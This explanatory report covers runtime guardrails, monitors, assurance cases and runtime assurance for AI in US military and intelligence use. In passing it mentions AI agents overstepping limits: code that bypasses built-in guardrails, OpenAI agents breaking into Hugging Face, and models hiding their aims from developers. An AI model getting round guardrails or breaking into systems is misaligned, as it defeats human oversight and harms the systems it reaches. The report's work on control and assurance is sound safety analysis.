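# Runtime Guardrails for AI in National Security: Which Claims of Confidence the Evidence Supports

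## What is a runtime guardrail, and what can be claimed for it?

A runtime guardrail is a mechanism that allows, blocks, changes, delays or escalates an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. AI companies and governments cite such mechanisms as a reason to trust AI in military and intelligence work. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks of the US Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the deal would not let the department use its models to power autonomous weapons, and that it was "confident that this cannot happen".

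OpenAI gave four grounds for that sentence: its "safety stack" (the filters and other protective software it runs around the model), deployment only in the cloud and not on devices, the wording of the contract, and existing law and policy. Of the four, only the safety stack contains runtime guardrails.

The word "confident" describes OpenAI, not the system. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, presents a distinction from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Trust is a state of the decision maker, trustworthiness is a state of the model, and credibility is the technical basis for both, which consists of verification, validation and measured uncertainty. Somebody can therefore trust a model that has no such basis. The evidence should also grow with the stakes. In the scheme that Acquesta adapts from computer simulation,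 judgement alone is enough for a low-consequence scoping study, but a high-consequence decision that rests on the model needs a full treatment of uncertainty and independent peer review.

It is also somewhat unclear what "this" refers to. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. In July 2026, OpenAI repeated its ban on directing such weapons, but the principles it published at the same time ask that humans decide the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, rather than every action a system takes. A drone that picks its own targets within those limits is an autonomous weapon on some definitions and not on others, so a claim that something cannot happen is hard to test until its author says which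 definition applies.

### What sets a guardrail apart from other safeguards

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse. A governance objective is a goal, such as "only authorised staff may see this". A technical control is a mechanism meant to achieve part of that goal. Runtime guardrails are the technical controls that intervene during execution. Assurance evidence, such as logs, signed records, test results and incident reports, shows which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. In OpenAI's case, the ban on directing autonomous weapons is an objective, cloud-only deployment is a technical control fixed at design time, and a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) is part of a guardrail if its output can stop something.

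A guardrail needs two working parts, a monitor and an enforcement point. The monitor observes the system and judges whether it is breaking a rule or about to break one. The enforcement point can still stop the output or action, and the AI system should have no way around it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent able to write code can in principle write code that bypasses guardrails built into the agent itself, which is a reason to put the enforcement point outside the agent.

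Training, by contrast, changes what the model tends to do and adds no separate part between the model and the world. In a reply that Amnesty International (2026) published, OpenAI said its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is intended to shape their responses. Such tendencies can differ between versions of a model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on contract documents in which the Pentagon sought a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, refusals observed in a public model are weak evidence of whether a custom one would refuse.

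Testing before release produces evidence but does not intervene in what a system does. Written policy depends on someone to follow it. The Pentagon's 2021 memo on responsible AI encourages real-time monitoring, but when the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI weapons and tools, three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Logs reviewed afterwards can show what went wrong and help prevent a repeat, but only after the harm has occurred.

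Koch judges whether a rule suits a guardrail by whether the system can observe the event before it happens, whether the rule is clear-cut, how much human judgement it needs, and whether a later review would come too late. His example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive orders" passes easily, since the software can look the vendor up in a list before it sends the order. "Supplier ranking should remain fair" fails, because nobody can write fairness as a simple check. On these criteria, a ban on mass domestic surveillance looks hard to enforce at runtime, because a filter can detect a request to match names against phone records but often can't determine whose records they are or what legal authority covers the search.

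### Four kinds of deployment

A high-consequence deployment is one in which a single failure could kill people, cause a grave security breach or start an escalation. Acquesta lists what makes such work harder than ordinary commercial use: sparse data, predictions beyond the range of that data, decisions under time pressure, and adversaries. A guardrail's requirements in these settings depend mostly on what a failure would cause and how much time there is to stop it.

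The mildest case is a chat assistant on a classified network. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data and for a more restricted tier above them. Such an assistant can give a wrong answer, help with a prohibited task or reveal material to a user who should not see it. A person normally reads the answer before anyone acts on it, so there may be minutes or hours to catch an error, but nobody can undo a disclosure once the user has read it.

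An agent that uses tools leaves less time to intervene. It sends messages, runs code or changes records by itself, and its actions may take effect less than a second after it decides on them. Pentagon staff already use such agents. The department counted thousands deployed in the first five months of GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Deleting a database or sending a message to the wrong recipient may be impossible to undo, and each step leading to it can look harmless.

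Decision-support software for targeting or intelligence makes recommendations, and a person acts on them. The projects in the watchdog's survey included tools that identify targets on the battlefield and process surveillance. A wrong recommendation can lead people to kill the wrong targets or mistake an accident for an attack. The commander decides how much time there is to check a recommendation, and errors are hard to spot because they look like plausible analysis.

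Software that steers a vehicle or weapon may leave only a fraction of a second to intervene, too little for a person. The guardrail therefore has to be automatic and act before the system reaches its limit. The Pentagon is building an organisation around such systems, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and leaders have set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

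### Four kinds of guardrail

A backup controller is a simple, trusted program that takes over from the AI before a vehicle or machine crosses a safety limit. Engineers call this method runtime assurance. It suits physical limits that a sensor can measure, such as altitude or distance.

A content filter checks what users send to a model and what the model returns, and flags or blocks anything it classifies as prohibited. Most of these filters are AI models themselves, so they also make mistakes.

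Limits on an agent's actions apply when the agent tries to use a tool. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests a design in which software intercepts each proposed call before it runs. The software allows the call, blocks it or returns it with corrections, and alerts a human if the agent keeps failing.

A human approval requirement blocks an action until a person agrees to it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a large fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a series of innocent-looking steps can lead up to the approval.

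### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can make two kinds of error, which need separate measures. The miss rate is the share of real violations it fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases it wrongly flags.

Two published tests show how differently these can come out. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US warhead stockpile. On synthetic prompts the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures fix the mix of the test. Every error was a miss, so if *p* is the harmful share, then 0.052 × *p* = 0.038, and *p* is about 0.73. The other test comes from Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail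 in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, who ran a public filter, Llama Guard 3, on a set of chatbot conversations. The same kind of arithmetic puts the unsafe share there at about 23%. Scaled to 100 cases and rounded, the results look like this:

| Per 100 cases | Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 69 | 12 |
| Violations missed | 4 | 11 |
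| Legitimate cases flagged | 0 | 8 |
| Legitimate cases passed | 27 | 69 |
| Miss rate (before rounding) | 5.2% | 46% |
| False alarm rate (before rounding) | 0% | 11% |

The columns show why overall accuracy is a poor summary. Llama Guard 3 labelled 81 of the 100 cases correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would have labelled 77 correctly, with a miss rate of 100%. The columns can't be used to rank the two filters, because the test cases differed in subject and difficulty.

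The zero in Anthropic's column also deserves some caution. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, of which roughly 80 would have been harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no errors on 80 of them about 45% of the time. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic relied on a further step that reviews flagged conversations together to clear them.

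Even a 1% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and a filter misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches 95 of 100 real attempts but also flags about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine. The operator can reduce false flags by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more real attempts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents, where stricter rules reduce catastrophic risk but also block harmless work. In a military setting, the blocked work may be urgent.

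### Five claims, and the evidence for each

People who say that a system "has guardrails" may mean any of five things, and the evidence a listener should ask for depends on which one they mean. The names used below are not standard terms in the field.

An existence claim is a claim that someone has specified and installed a guardrail, such as OpenAI's statement that it runs a safety stack. Supporting it requires a specification and an inspection of the deployed system. Brown (2026), in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, calls this a claim about architecture and distinguishes it from the claim that a guardrail works, which requires evidence of the conditions under which it works and how reliably. The distinction holds even though Brown has an interest in it, as the head of a firm that sells tests of whether guardrails work.

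An operation claim is that the stated guardrail was running, unaltered, when the system was used. Ordinary logs support this claim only as far as one trusts whoever keeps them. Attestation provides stronger evidence, using cryptography to show that particular software ran on a particular machine. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the guardrail's code as it loads, then signs a record linking that fingerprint to the input and the response. A user can check the record against the public code. The system detected all 210 simulated acts of tampering. The guardrail it ran was Llama Guard 3, the content filter that missed 46% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a service that runs its models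 in this protected way.

A performance claim gives a miss rate and a false alarm rate on a stated test. Anthropic's 94.8% figure is an example. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what the test cases were, who wrote them, how hard anyone tried to get past the filter, and how closely the test resembles real use. Anthropic's post describes flags and later review, not blocked replies, so the figure measures a monitor's performance and doesn't show how often a complete guardrail would prevent the harm.

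A rate claim states how often harmful failures occur in real use, for instance that fewer than one conversation in a million ends with usable help towards a weapon. It requires a count of uses and a count of harmful failures, including those nobody noticed. The second count is difficult to obtain because missed violations are not flagged. Anthropic reported that its classifier performed well on live traffic and caught test queries from staff who did not know it was there. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish a rate of harmful failures.

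An impossibility claim is a claim that a stated harm cannot occur, either absolutely or under listed assumptions. The conditional version can sometimes be supported. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested agents with fixed rules written in code around their tools. Without the rules, between 20% and 78% of runs broke a requirement that code could enforce. With the rules, such violations were "prevented by construction", provided that the code is correct, the agent cannot bypass it, and the requirement can be expressed in code. An impossibility claim needs a proof or a complete argument, plus separate evidence that each assumption holds in the deployed system.

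OpenAI's sentence about autonomous weapons is an impossibility claim, and of the grounds it gives, only the cloud-only design could support a claim of that type. Contracts and laws can forbid an act but cannot make it impossible. Classifiers miss some cases, so they can support a performance claim and perhaps, after long use, a rate claim. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which the agreement does not provide. That would rule out a weapon that has to work without a connection, but would not by itself rule out one that takes instructions from a cloud model over a data link. The claim therefore needs either a definition of autonomous weapon that excludes such a system or evidence that something else blocks it.

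## How does an assurance case turn evidence into a justified claim?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use in stated conditions. It shows how the grounds for a claim combine and which of them would have to fail for the claim to be false. A list of grounds, like the four OpenAI gave for its confidence about autonomous weapons, leaves both unstated. Engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case if it covers only safety. Such documents are common in aviation and nuclear power, and regulators often base their approval on one.

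### The parts of a case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the argument as a hierarchy with one claim about the whole system at the top. Each argument step supports a claim either with narrower subclaims or with evidence, such as a measurement, an experiment or an inspection of the design, and every branch has to end in evidence. The top claim holds only under its operating conditions, which cover who uses the system, for what and where. The argument also depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on critical computer systems for decades, think that identifying these assumptions is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering effort.

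Building an assurance case starts with a search for hazards. In one common method, engineers ask what might happen if each output of the system were late, wrong or missing. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions such as what happens if the output is a lie. A remedy can also introduce new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system reduces the danger from fire, but engineers then have to consider what happens when it fails.

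A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. The people making the case must answer it or accept it as remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong case should be indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge meaning that no further true information would overturn the justification. Nobody can demonstrate that for a real system, so in practice the standard is a search thorough enough that reviewers are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the case records them. In Assurance 2.0, their version of the method, argument steps should also rest on established theories, and critics should actively challenge those steps.

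### A small case for one guardrail

For example, an assistant might summarise intelligence reports for analysts on a classified network. Some of the reports could expose a human source, and only named analysts may open them. The hazard is that a summary shows material from these restricted reports to somebody else. The guardrail's rule is that a summary must not contain material from any report its reader isn't allowed to open. A monitor compares each draft with the restricted reports, and a gateway withholds any draft that the monitor flags.

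The top claim might be that no more than one summary in 100,000 shows a reader restricted material, during one year of use by one agency, with a named version of the assistant and a named set of report collections. If the agency installs a new model or gives allied officers access, the claim no longer covers what it is doing. Three subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
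| The rule captures the hazard | Hazard analysis with analysts and security officers | Facts from several unrestricted reports can identify a source when a summary puts them together |
| The monitor detects breaches | Tests on drafts with planted restricted passages | The testers planted copied sentences, but the assistant paraphrases |
| The block takes effect | Inspection of the gateway, and tests under heavy load | An overloaded monitor returns no verdict, and the gateway then releases the draft |

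The overload problem is the easiest to fix. Engineers can set the gateway to withhold any draft that has no verdict, then switch the monitor off and check that nothing gets out. Analysts would then get no summaries during an outage, which could matter in a crisis. The paraphrase problem requires new tests, preferably run by people who did not build the monitor, and the measured miss rate will probably rise. The problem of combined facts may have no good solution, because nobody can list every revealing combination in advance. In that case, the agency could narrow the top claim to material taken from restricted reports and have a responsible official accept the remaining risk.

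The rates in the subclaims multiply, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose one draft in 1,000 would expose a source, the rule covers 99% of those drafts, the monitor flags 95% of the ones the rule covers, and the gateway stops 99.9% of the ones the monitor flags. The guardrail then stops 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94%, of the dangerous drafts. In 100,000 summaries, 100 would be dangerous and about six would reach a reader, so the claim of no more than one is false. For the claim to hold, the guardrail would have to stop 99% of the dangerous drafts. The rule covers only 99%, so even a perfect monitor and gateway would only just be enough. A team that works only on the monitor's accuracy could easily miss this limit.

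### Guards simpler than the AI

The case above relies on the claim that the assistant produces one dangerous draft in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a trustworthiness perspective, in which developers seek assurance for the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, testing and internal guardrails. They favour the dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and base their confidence on the system around it.

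Their reason is that testing alone cannot support the very low failure rates that critical systems need, for statistical reasons that a later section explains. Builders of aircraft controls supplement testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and its inner workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the model as a part that will sometimes be wrong, and use other parts to catch its errors before they do harm. That works only if the requirements are clear enough for a guard to recognise an error. They also consider recovery after a failure, but do not think it can be the main strategy where the harm is irreversible, such as when a source's name leaks.

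The less credit an assurance case gives the model, the larger the share of dangerous drafts the guardrail must stop. With the one-in-1,000 figure, the guardrail had to stop 99% of them. If the case gives the model no credit, it must assume that every draft could be dangerous, and the guardrail must stop 99.999%. A monitor that judges language is unlikely to reach that rate.

A simpler guard might support the claim. Before the assistant receives any report, ordinary access-control software can compare the report's label with the reader's permissions and withhold it if they do not match. The assistant cannot copy or paraphrase a report it never received, so this removes the paraphrase defeater. The software is also short enough for engineers to examine completely, and perhaps to prove correct. However, the argument now assumes that the labels are right and that the assistant does not carry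 material over from another analyst's session, and the danger from combined facts remains.

Not every hazard allows such a guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which requires AI. Rules about the meaning of text raise the same difficulty, since a filter that refuses help with planning an attack has to identify the purpose of a request. Bloomfield and Rushby propose backing up guards that use AI with layers of simpler or different guards, down to conventionally engineered ones. They accept that real systems will fall somewhere between the two perspectives.

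They also want confidence to rest on the whole system, because parts that each work as specified can still cause an accident together. This often happens because the engineers defined the system too narrowly and left out the people and organisations around the machine. In the example, even if the gateway worked perfectly, an analyst with permission might paste a summary into a message to someone without permission.

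### Arguing that the model can be trusted

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; control measures are strong enough to prevent one; the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one; or, with much more powerful AI, the developer defers to credible AI advisers. Runtime guardrails are control measures. When AISI, the British government's AI safety and security institute, described its own plans, it thought capability tests were enough for the models that existed then, because those models could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Such tests would not be enough for more capable models.

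An argument from trustworthiness can cover cases for which nobody knows how to write a rule, but the evidence for it is weak. In the forum discussion *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Joshua Clymer describes a flaw rare enough to stay hidden in evaluations but common enough to appear in deployment. A thousand good answers do little to exclude a fault that occurs once in a million answers, and such a fault could be catastrophic if it made the model hostile.

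OpenAI's practice mixes the two perspectives. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend, so it relies heavily on isolated test environments and monitoring instead. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, it also concluded that isolation alone is not enough. OpenAI expects both alignment and system-level controls to matter more as models gain wider access in deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably ask what new evidence about the model justifies relying more on its alignment just as its mistakes can have wider effects.

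### The Nimrod safety case

A complete assurance case can still be wrong. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had completed a safety case for the aircraft type the year before, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

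The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the accident, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, and that a careful one would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Many hazards were still open or unclassified when the contractor handed the work over. He blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to paperwork. He recommended calling it a "risk case" instead, to direct attention to what might go wrong.

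The people involved in the Nimrod case had accepted the top claim before they examined the argument for it, so they had little reason to look for defeaters. An agency that has used a summary assistant for a year without a known leak could make the same mistake. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, so involving an outside organisation does not prove that anyone has seriously challenged the argument.

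One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, or whether decisions would be worse without them. Airliners have a good safety record, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as support for the way the industry assures its aircraft. But investigators also examine incidents, and regulators order repairs and sometimes ground a fleet, as US regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, so the record does not show how much the written argument adds. A better test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, give only one group a structured argument as well, and count how many planted flaws each group finds.

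There is little evidence that assurance cases improve decisions about AI, and much of what their supporters offer is expert opinion. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, and says working on safety cases improved his own understanding of how to reduce risk. But a worry raised in the same forum discussion is that a team told to argue for safety will reason towards the answer it wants. Defeaters are the usual remedy for that bias, but they help only if somebody has the time and standing to press them.

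### Who decides what is safe enough

Even a sound argument needs a target, such as a risk threshold. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing established risk thresholds with vaguer terms that they define themselves. Khlaaf and West, both at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, call this "safety revisionism".

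Their account of the proper order comes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Technical experts estimate a risk, society decides through its institutions how much of it to accept, and a safety case then shows that a system meets that threshold. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers also use safety integrity levels, which grade a protective function by how often it may fail when needed. The lowest level allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%.

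On that scale, the 5.2% miss rate of Anthropic's nuclear classifier would fall in the lowest band, and Llama Guard 3's 46% would fall outside the scale. The comparison is rough, because a safety integrity level applies to a particular hazard in a particular system, which neither test measured. But it gives some idea of how far a good content filter falls short of the protection expected at a chemical plant or a reactor.

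Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers reverse this order. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, describes a robustness target based on a safety case, whereas a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target already set. Other developers propose to argue that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West also argue that general tests of a model help little, because safety depends on how the model is used. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. In defence, an official responsible for managing risk may see the words "safety case" and wrongly assume that the system has met the military standard associated with the term.

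The objection about thresholds is strong, because nobody can say whether the summary assistant's six leaks in 100,000 are acceptable until somebody with authority sets a limit. The objection does not depend on Khlaaf and West's claim that companies use talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker standards, which is harder to establish. Choosing the limit is also hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance might mean a failure rate of around one in a thousand and strong assurance one in a billion, but they call such allocations speculative and want more analysis of where AI risks belong.

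### What developers reply

People who write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, concede much of this. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides what is unacceptable. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketches a case about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers, and says the sketch lacks crucial details that a strong case would need. The assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) go further in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finding significant limitations in the safety-case work of AI alignment researchers.

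The defence is that an imperfect written argument is better than none, because others can challenge it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

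The procedure has some promising features, which the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜, 2026). Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the case and separately estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine the argument, OpenAI activates a plan to pause the affected runs. The dissenting report is in effect an organised search for defeaters, and the plan to pause covers the possibility that a case stops being true after its approval.

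The guidelines have two limits that matter for national security. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. A case made under them would not show that a guardrail works on a classified network. Also, whoever writes the dissenting report and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. Even if they are sincere, Khlaaf and West's question about who sets the acceptable risk still applies.

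In November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and would be based partly on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI also said society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But the proposal left enforcement and the role of governments open, and outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI published, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. Perplexity also measures a model's capability, not how often any harm occurs, so a limit based on it would not be a risk threshold in Starr's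 sense.

### Grading the evidence

A buyer who cannot get a full assurance case can still ask how developed the evidence is. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) offer a scoring scheme for this in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*. Most of them work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. An expert scores an AI system for a specific task on five dimensions: how well its performance is known, how well its bias and robustness have been measured, its transparency, its safety and security, and its usability. Each score runs from 1, where users get no substantive information, to 4, where the evidence is comprehensive and takes account of the people using the system. To earn a score, a system must meet every criterion at that level.

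Their first example is ChatGPT with GPT-4, by now an old model, answering questions about nuclear science for an analyst who checks compliance with nonproliferation agreements:

| Dimension | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | Public science tests existed, but none of the results were for this task |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | Researchers had studied both, but not for nuclear questions |
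| Transparency | 1 | Users could not inspect the model's internal values |
| Safety and security | 2 | Users could not verify the protections, and their inputs went to OpenAI |
| Usability | 3 | The interface was intuitive and well documented |

The safety and security score bears most directly on guardrails. ChatGPT had guardrails that blocked attempts at misuse, and OpenAI had experts attack its models before release. Steinmetz and colleagues considered the guardrails themselves advanced enough for level 3 but gave a 2, partly because OpenAI did not publish the detailed results and users had to trust its vetting. In the previous section's terms, the evidence supported the existence claim, but an analyst could not check a performance claim.

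The scores grade what people know about a system, not the probability that it is safe. The second example, PhaseNet, is a model that picks out earthquake signals in sensor data. The version that Steinmetz and colleagues scored finds about 80% of them, give or take five percentage points, and misses the rest. It still earned a 3 for performance, higher than ChatGPT, because researchers had measured its performance on the task itself and estimated the uncertainty.

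## When can a guardrail be proved to work?

PhaseNet's score is based on measurement. For some guardrails, engineers can instead prove that if certain assumptions hold, a given failure cannot happen. The main method is runtime assurance, which relies on a trusted backup controller. It is much harder to apply to rules that depend on what something means or who somebody is than to limits on physical motion.

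### How the backup takes over

The untrusted controller, which may be an AI or a human pilot, proposes a command many times a second. Before the command reaches the brakes or the control surfaces, the monitor predicts where the vehicle would be at the next check. If the backup could still keep the vehicle within the limit from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over with a simple, thoroughly studied manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. The monitor only has to check that this escape would remain available, not whether the command is sensible.

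A guardrail has to check whether the vehicle can keep obeying the rule, not just whether it is obeying it now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it still obeys the rule, but nothing can stop it in time. A state here means the vehicle's position, its speed and anything else that affects its motion. The paper calls all the states that currently obey the rule the constraint set. The safe set is the smaller group of those states from which the vehicle can go on obeying the rule for all future time with the control available to it.

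*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, describes a recoverable state as one from which the backup is sure to stay safe and also to give control back eventually. A car that has stopped just short of the wall and cannot reverse is safe but not recoverable, because the AI can never resume driving.

The proof of safety is short. The vehicle starts in the safe set, the monitor passes only commands that keep it there, and the backup never takes it out. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works internally, so developers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating it. But Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

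### A worked example

Suppose an AI is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 20 metres per second. The vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and a monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the AI accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The vehicle then covers 2.0 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 20.2² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40.8 metres. The monitor must therefore brake if it finds the vehicle less than 42.8 metres from the wall, because by the next check it may be too late to stop.

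Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At one check, the vehicle is just over 42.8 metres from the wall, so the monitor lets the AI accelerate for another tenth of a second. The brakes come on 40.8 metres from the wall, but the vehicle now needs 51 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the vehicle has on a wet road.

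Braking is one of five things the proof takes for granted. The table shows what happens in the same worst case when one of them is false and the others hold:

| Assumption | How it could be false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors measure the distance correctly | The reading is 1 metre too long | Hits the wall at about 3 m/s |
| The model of the vehicle's motion is right | The brakes deliver 4 m/s², not 5 | Hits the wall at about 9 m/s |
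| Checks happen on time | The monitor skips one check | Hits the wall at about 5 m/s |
| The rule describes the harm | A person is standing in front of the wall | The proof does not cover the person |
| The backup works | The brakes do not respond | Hits the wall at 20 m/s or more |

Engineers can weaken some of these assumptions. Instead of a single braking figure, they can use a range in the model and design the monitor for the worst case. If they allow for braking as weak as 4 m/s², the monitor has to act by 53 metres. On a dry road, it then intervenes about ten metres, or half a second, earlier than it needs to. The proof still assumes that braking never falls below 4 m/s², so it would not hold on ice.

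The monitor and the backup are also software. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, de Niz (2020), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a bug or a cyberattack can corrupt them, and that even a correct command can arrive too late to prevent a crash. De Niz describes a design that keeps the guard in protected memory beneath the untrusted software, with a separate timer that triggers it before the deadline. In a military setting, the proof's assumptions should include this protection, because an enemy who can delay the guard or feed false data to its sensors could defeat it even if the mathematics is correct.

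### Switching control or correcting it

The Simplex architecture, the older and simpler design, either passes the AI's command through unchanged or replaces it completely with the backup's. Some versions return control to the AI as soon as the danger has passed, and others keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a human operator's approval. The switch can be abrupt, and if the vehicle stays near the boundary, control can jump back and forth, which wears out machinery and unsettles passengers.

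Active set invariance filtering corrects the command instead. At each moment it looks for the command closest to the AI's that satisfies a barrier condition:

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin changes under the proposed command. Engineers choose the function α, which is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin increases. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the edge.

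For the vehicle and the wall, the margin is the distance left over after braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* the speed. Take the simple choice α(*h*) = *h*, so that a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and ignore the delay between checks for the filter. If the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and the AI asks for its full acceleration of 2 m/s², the two designs send these commands:

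| Distance to wall | Margin | Simplex | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 42 m | 2 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 4.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter makes the smallest correction that its condition allows, but with this choice of α it starts correcting at 68 metres, long before Simplex intervenes. With α(*h*) = 5*h*, it would start at about 46 metres and brake more sharply. Which design interferes less depends on such choices and on what the vehicle is for.

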